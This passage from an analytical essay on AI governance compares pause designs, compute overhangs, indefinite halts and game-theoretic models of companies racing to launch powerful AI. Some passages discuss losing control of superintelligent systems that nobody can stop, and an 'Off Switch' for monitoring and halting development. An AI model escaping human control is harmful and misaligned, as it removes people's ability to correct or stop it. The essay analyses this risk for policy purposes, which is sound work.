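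These rules fix the delay but leave the risk uncertain, and a ceiling does the opposite. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling is a year late if safety research is as productive as he assumes. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government would probably prefer to fix the dates if it mainly fears losing its lead, and prefer the ceiling if it mainly fears the AI.

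A speed limit could also change as people learn more. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn about a technology's dangers. This favours rules that regulators can adjust, though the best rule for the worst case may not be the best on average. Their result concerns uncertainty about the danger, whereas Gan studies uncertainty about how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project's compute floors are adaptive in a looser sense, because the government would raise or lower them as it measured AI's capabilities.

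### Should a pause come early or late?

Under Gan's basic assumptions, a pause is most useful at the start and eventually does more harm than good. A later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge from weak models soon goes out of date. Bostrom's case for pausing after AGI exists depends on the first possibility.

Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which all the computing power for capability research goes to safety instead. Month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, and the risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

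| Productivity of safety research at the final level | Knowledge still useful at the final level | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

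Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by three percentage points. Waiting too long is a much bigger mistake, because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. The hazard also passes Gan's ceiling in month 13, and a pause that starts after that can't undo it.

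The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when AI can help more with safety research and government. It would be right if productivity rose far more than threefold, which is possible but hard to predict.

"Early" in this comparison still means the point at which AI automates software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now. Amodei's analogy with bacteria is a reason not to start too soon, because people may learn little from weak models, and what they learn may not apply to strong ones.

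However, there are practical reasons not to wait until the last moment to restrict AI. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed point when AI passes a more dangerous one. Starting with mild restrictions would give regulators practice before they needed to do anything drastic.

### The overhang argument

A pause on training doesn't stop people from making chips. When the pause ends, developers may have a large overhang, a stock of unused hardware or algorithms that allows a sudden jump in capability. The AI Futures Project warns that, with such an overhang, the collapse of a long international agreement could set off very fast progress.

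Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of the effect. In the scenario, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, so growth in computing power alone doubles the speed every 12 months. If a company pauses for a year at the start, then resumes with its usual share of a larger stock of computers, the month T in which it finishes satisfies

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1,

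which gives T ≈ 23. The year's pause delays the final level by only about five months. The company goes through the first stages after the pause twice as fast as it otherwise would have, and through the last ones about a third faster.

In Gan's model, pausing at the start and then moving faster through the later stages makes the world safer, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The pause adds only 0.028 to the total hazard because the models in use are weak, while the faster progress later reduces it by 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the models in use during it are already dangerous.

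But this result assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast developers take it. People who worry about an overhang usually think faster steps are more dangerous, because a sudden jump would leave little time to test one system before building the next. If taking a step twice as fast also made it twice as dangerous, the first steps after the pause would carry double the step risk.

The evidence for an overhang is indirect. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and developers have tended to use new computing power soon after it became available. But advanced AI development has never resumed after a long pause, so nobody knows how fast progress would then be.

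One reply is that regulators can keep limiting speed after the pause. Learn-then-replay does this by having the company repeat its original path instead of using all its new computers for capability research. This works only while the rules remain in force, and an overhang is most dangerous when the rules suddenly collapse. For such a collapse, the AI Futures Project suggests "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that a country that broke the agreement would also lose the chips it had stockpiled.

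Another reply is that a long ban would make chips less profitable, so companies would buy fewer. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but acknowledges that a company limited to a certain share might buy more chips to regain its speed. The AI Futures Project's pause also lets companies earn money by serving customers, and they could spend some of it on chips to use for training as soon as the pause ended.

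Destroying chips would not remove an overhang of ideas. If a pause restricted only how companies use their computers, people could still work out better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research on better algorithms. This would deal with the problem, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres.

### Other ways a pause can fail

Bostrom recommends a short pause in many of the cases he models, but he also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". He lists an overhang among the dangers, and other dangerous technologies would keep advancing during a long pause.

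A pause can also waste the time it gains. If companies use all their computers to serve customers, safety research depends entirely on what people can learn by studying models already in use. The AI Futures Project would like to add a minimum amount of computing for safety research but expects regulators to have trouble distinguishing that research from work on capabilities.

Under a risk cap, companies would press the assessors to say their models were safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse, since it is much clearer whether a company has broken the rule. A monthly risk cap also gives companies little reason to do safety research that would help only years later.

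A pause can make the theft of AI models either less or more likely. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so a country that races ahead may be developing AI that its rivals will steal. Slowing down gives companies time to improve their security, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its six-week delay. But pausing once models are highly capable also gives thieves more time to steal one.

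### The case for stopping indefinitely

Some people think that a year or two would be far too short. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an international halt to advanced AI until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without risking catastrophe. They think this could take decades. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

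They argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence with almost no understanding of how it works and no reliable way to control it. They consider human extinction the likely result. If they are right, waiting for clear evidence of danger is a poor plan, because the first clear evidence could be a system that nobody can stop.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high if companies carry on much as they do now or the US government races to develop AI itself. They admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy. A halt would also carry some danger of locking in a bad political system.

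Gan's arithmetic supports a long halt if safety research is much less productive than he assumes. At a tenth of that productivity, the minimum of 17.2 months becomes 172 months, or more than 14 years. A one-year pause would then achieve very little. Someone who thinks researchers don't yet understand the problem could reasonably expect productivity to be that low, and Gan has no measurements to prove them wrong.

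In the same model, halting development alone would leave the risk from AI systems already in use. When AI first automates software engineering, its state hazard is 0.00235 a month. Using such systems for ten years without learning anything would carry a 25% chance of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher would halt both the development and deployment of frontier systems, which would avoid much of this danger. Stopping before AI reached that level would avoid more of it.

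Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise standards.

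This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a worldwide halt is possible. Barnett and Scher respond to this doubt by separating the ability to halt from the decision to halt. They want countries to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. The Off Switch would be useful even to people who expect to need only a short pause, because governments could enforce one without inventing the methods in a crisis. It could also help against terrorists who want to use AI.

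But an off switch would give great power to whoever controlled it, and a halt without an end date would need somebody to decide when confidence was justified. If the standard were certainty, the halt would never end. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports preparing to restrain AI when safety requires it, and argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. But it also argues that supporters should accept that, as people learn more about the risks, the available restraints may turn out to have downsides that outweigh their benefits.

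## What happens to the timing when rivals compete?

Most of the models so far have a single decision-maker, who picks a launch date on behalf of humanity or of everyone now alive. In reality, several companies and governments are choosing, and their interests differ. Binder noticed that this difference in interests alone can bring the launch forward. In his model, the acceptable step risk rises with the background hazard. A government that fears nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, because a war could destroy the government and leave most of humanity alive. If safety work removes 10% of the step risk each year, a government facing a hazard of 1% a year would launch once the step risk fell to 9%, while humanity, facing a hazard of 0.1% a year, would wait until it fell to 1%.

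Because of this gap, publishing a safety technique can raise total risk. Suppose the step risk is 20% and a new technique cuts it to 8%. If everyone waited for humanity's threshold, the technique would lower total risk, including the background risk during the wait, from about 4% to 3%. But 8% is low enough for the government to launch at once.

Whether the technique then does harm depends on what the government would have done without it. If nothing had stopped the government, it would have launched about eight years later at a step risk of 9% and a total risk of nearly 10%, so the technique helps. But those eight years might have brought an agreement to wait for humanity's threshold. On these numbers, the technique raises the expected risk if the chance of such an agreement was above about 31%.

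Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove more dangerously once the law required safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI companies without taking a view on how large the effect is. The effect can't be large for a company already going as fast as it can, because a safer method can't make it go faster. It matters more for a developer holding back a finished system because of the danger.

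### Racing for a prize

Developers may also launch early because they want to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each decides once how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine the chance of avoiding disaster.

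Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities. Let *s* be the leader's level of precaution, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and let Δ be its lead in ability. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth nothing to either team. The parameter *e* is called enmity, because it measures how much worse it is to lose. The second team can accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*)*s*, or cut its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ, win, and expect about *s* − Δ. It prefers to cut them if

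s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't take more precautions than Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises it to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when teams know more about one another's abilities.

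*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, adds this kind of race to Jones's model of growth and risk. In Jones's example, the best choice for everyone was to use AI for 40 years, with a 67% chance of survival. Currie supposes that the loser of the race gets 30% less consumption than the winner. If the lead is worth at least 3.6 years of AI use, the leader can stop after 40 years and still win. If the lead is half that, the leader has to continue for the equivalent of 139 years before its rival gives up, and the chance of survival falls to 25%. Currie says the size of the lead has no clear real-world meaning in this model, so these figures only show how sharply the outcome can depend on it.

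### When both sides bear the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a race. His model uses real options theory, which treats the chance to make an irreversible investment as an option that may be worth keeping open. Normally, uncertainty and the danger of an expensive mistake are reasons to wait.

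Two developers can each launch an AI worth V, which changes unpredictably over time. Safety work raises π, the chance that a launch succeeds. Launching costs I, and whoever launches first takes the whole prize. A failed launch costs each developer D, regardless of which of them launched. The expected payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I  
second: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V > I/π, however large D is. But the developer's expected payoff from launching is positive only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because each developer launches there even though it expects a net loss.

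Suppose π is 80%, I is 1 and D is 20. The suicide region then covers AI values from 1.25 to 6.25. If the AI is worth 5, a developer expects −1 from launching first and −4 from coming second. Both developers would get zero if neither launched.

| Value of the AI | If the rival is about to launch | If the rival will wait | Better for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Let it go first | Wait | Wait |
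| 1.25 to 6.25 | Launch first | Wait | Wait |
| 6.25 to 11.25 | Launch first | Launch | Wait |
| Above 11.25 | Launch first | Launch | Launch |

Tan's argument leaves out the third column. He compares launching with being beaten, on the grounds that rivals accelerate by default once a race is under way. But a worse catastrophe does deter a developer unless it is sure that somebody else will launch. Let *q* be the chance that the rival launches if this developer doesn't. With the AI worth 5, waiting is worth −4*q* and launching is worth −1, so the developer should launch only if *q* is above 25%. If D doubles to 40, waiting is worth −8*q* and launching is worth −5, so *q* has to be above 62.5%.

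Tan also assumes that the rival would launch at the same level of risk. If the rival launched only after the step risk had fallen below 5%, the loss from coming second would be less than 1. Waiting would then be better even for a developer certain to lose the race.

A pause is easier to arrange in the second row, the suicide region, than in the third. The third row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by launching whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise to wait is worthless there unless somebody can enforce it. In the suicide region, each developer wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will. RAND, an American research organization, published a two-player model with a similar result in 2025. According to Tan, mutual restraint is stable in that model when the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first.

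Tan's argument is stronger when each developer considers itself the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its own launch would succeed 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. It would then lose 6 by coming second. Even if the AI were worth nothing, the developer would rather launch first, because it would lose only 5. In this case a larger D makes the race worse, because the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to launch before a rival they consider careless.

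### Rivals who can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and examines what such an agreement would require.

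In the model, two firms develop AI until each chooses to stop for good. Developing more powerful AI risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while using existing AI does not. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops AI beyond a definite limit. At that limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

If news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one example, firms discount future profits at 10% a year and racing creates a hazard rate of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is then self-enforcing if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Noticing sooner than that should be very easy, but the 15-year threshold assumes each firm knows that the other is rational.

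The standard is stricter if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose it sees only about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to. The effect of faster detection is then surprising:

- If noticing a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average, both firms may stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race.
- If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has really stopped.
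- If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival soon follows.

A small increase in transparency can therefore be worse than no increase, although a large one is better. The figures are illustrative, and such a small amount of trust can be enough because the hazard is extremely high.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A firm that slows down can usually speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, and the hazard then rises as that gap widens.

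When racing carries little danger, each firm races whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, racing forever is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all favour pacing.

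One of their examples falls in the middle range and starts with a firm slightly ahead of its rival. Payoffs are measured relative to the firm's current profits:

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then keeps pace with safety | Catches up, then does the same | 0.370 |

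The first two figures are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas. The leader loses very little by slowing down if the rival keeps racing, and gains considerably more if the rival slows down too. If the leader can tell what the rival is doing as soon as the rival catches up, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival will join in is above 17%. These payoffs count only the firm's profits, so a leader that also cared about everyone else's lives would slow down at even lower odds.

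The pacing arrangement becomes harder to keep if firms can hide their progress. A firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and the lead grows the longer its internal models stay hidden. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies could shorten that time.

### The number of firms and their resources

The two-player models can't show how the number of competitors affects the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. One way to see why is to imagine two of the firms merging, since they would no longer have a reason to race each other.

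They also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though they expect to end up worse off, much as in Tan's suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. In their model, a limit on each company's chips would therefore delay AGI but could make it either safer or more dangerous. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

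### Where the models disagree

| Change | Models in which it makes the race safer | Models in which it may not |
|---|---|---|
| A larger lead | Armstrong and colleagues; Currie; Tan, if the leader can verify it | Fudenberg and Koh (pacing) |
| More trust or less enmity | Armstrong and colleagues; Currie; Fudenberg and Koh (stopping) | None |
| Better information about rivals | Fudenberg and Koh (pacing) | Armstrong and colleagues; Tan, near the end; Fudenberg and Koh (stopping), at middling speeds of detection |
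| Greater shared danger | Both of Fudenberg and Koh's | Tan; Currie |
| Liability for whoever launches | Tan | None |
| Sharing the gains | Tan; Armstrong and colleagues and Currie, as lower enmity | None |

The disagreement about information arises mostly because rivals can respond to each other in some models but not in others. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information about a close competitor only to decide how many precautions to cut. Firms that can watch one another and react can use the same information to reward restraint. Tan expects verification to calm a race while neither side is close to launching. Near the end, verification could intensify the race, because a developer that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system first.

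A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions and still win, which is why a larger lead is better in Armstrong's model. But if pacing means letting the rival catch up, a leader with a larger lead also has more to lose by pacing. In the example above, a leader that earned more than about 2.4 times its rival's profits would do better to race forever than to start pacing at once.

Tan's two remedies change the payoffs directly. One is to require developers to deposit money in advance, which they forfeit if they launch an uncertified system. He calculates that the deposit should be 2D, because the catastrophe costs two developers D each. In the example that is 40, for an AI worth 5, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. However, his equation applies the penalty only when the launch fails, whereas his text applies it to any uncertified launch. If developers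 were certain to lose the deposit, 8 would deter them as much as 40 charged only on failure. That is still more than the AI is worth, but smaller deposits would deter some launches.

The other remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AI. With these numbers, guaranteeing the loser 44% of the prize would make both developers wait until a launch was good for the two of them together. The clause would be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power and so could refuse to pay.

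### "If we don't build it, they will"

According to the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the usual answer to why companies are still building something so dangerous is that if they don't, somebody else will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him.

The strict form of the argument is that one developer's restraint changes nothing. This is true only if a rival would launch on the same date and just as dangerously whatever that developer did. Even then, joining the race would only change who won and would not make anyone safer, so a company that relied on this argument could not also claim to be racing for humanity's sake.

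If one developer holds back, powerful AI arrives on the same date only if a rival is level or ahead and its progress doesn't depend on that developer. If the leader stops, the rival still has to catch up, and may take longer without the leader's published methods to copy or its progress to worry about. The AI Futures Project thought China would need about a year to catch up with the United States. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a year's delay would lower a 20% step risk to about 18%, a small but real reduction in return for giving up first place.

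Restraint could make matters worse if the rival is more careless. Suppose the leader's launch would have a step risk of 20% and the rival's 30%. At the same rate of safety progress, the rival would need about four years to reach 20%. Handing over the lead would therefore reduce the step risk only if it delayed the launch by more than four years. This is the best argument for a careful developer to stay in the race, although it depends on the developer correctly judging how careful it is.

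The argument that "they will build it anyway" also assumes that the rival won't respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader needed only a 17% chance that its rival would slow down too for slowing down to be worthwhile. In Tan's model, with the AI worth 5, a developer needed a 75% chance that its rival would wait. With five independent rivals, each would have to be about 94% likely to wait. Tan's model requires more trust because a launch is final and the loser gets nothing, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that slows down too soon loses only a small lead before it can speed up again. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to launch a finished system when several rivals are ready to launch than to avoid slowing down early.
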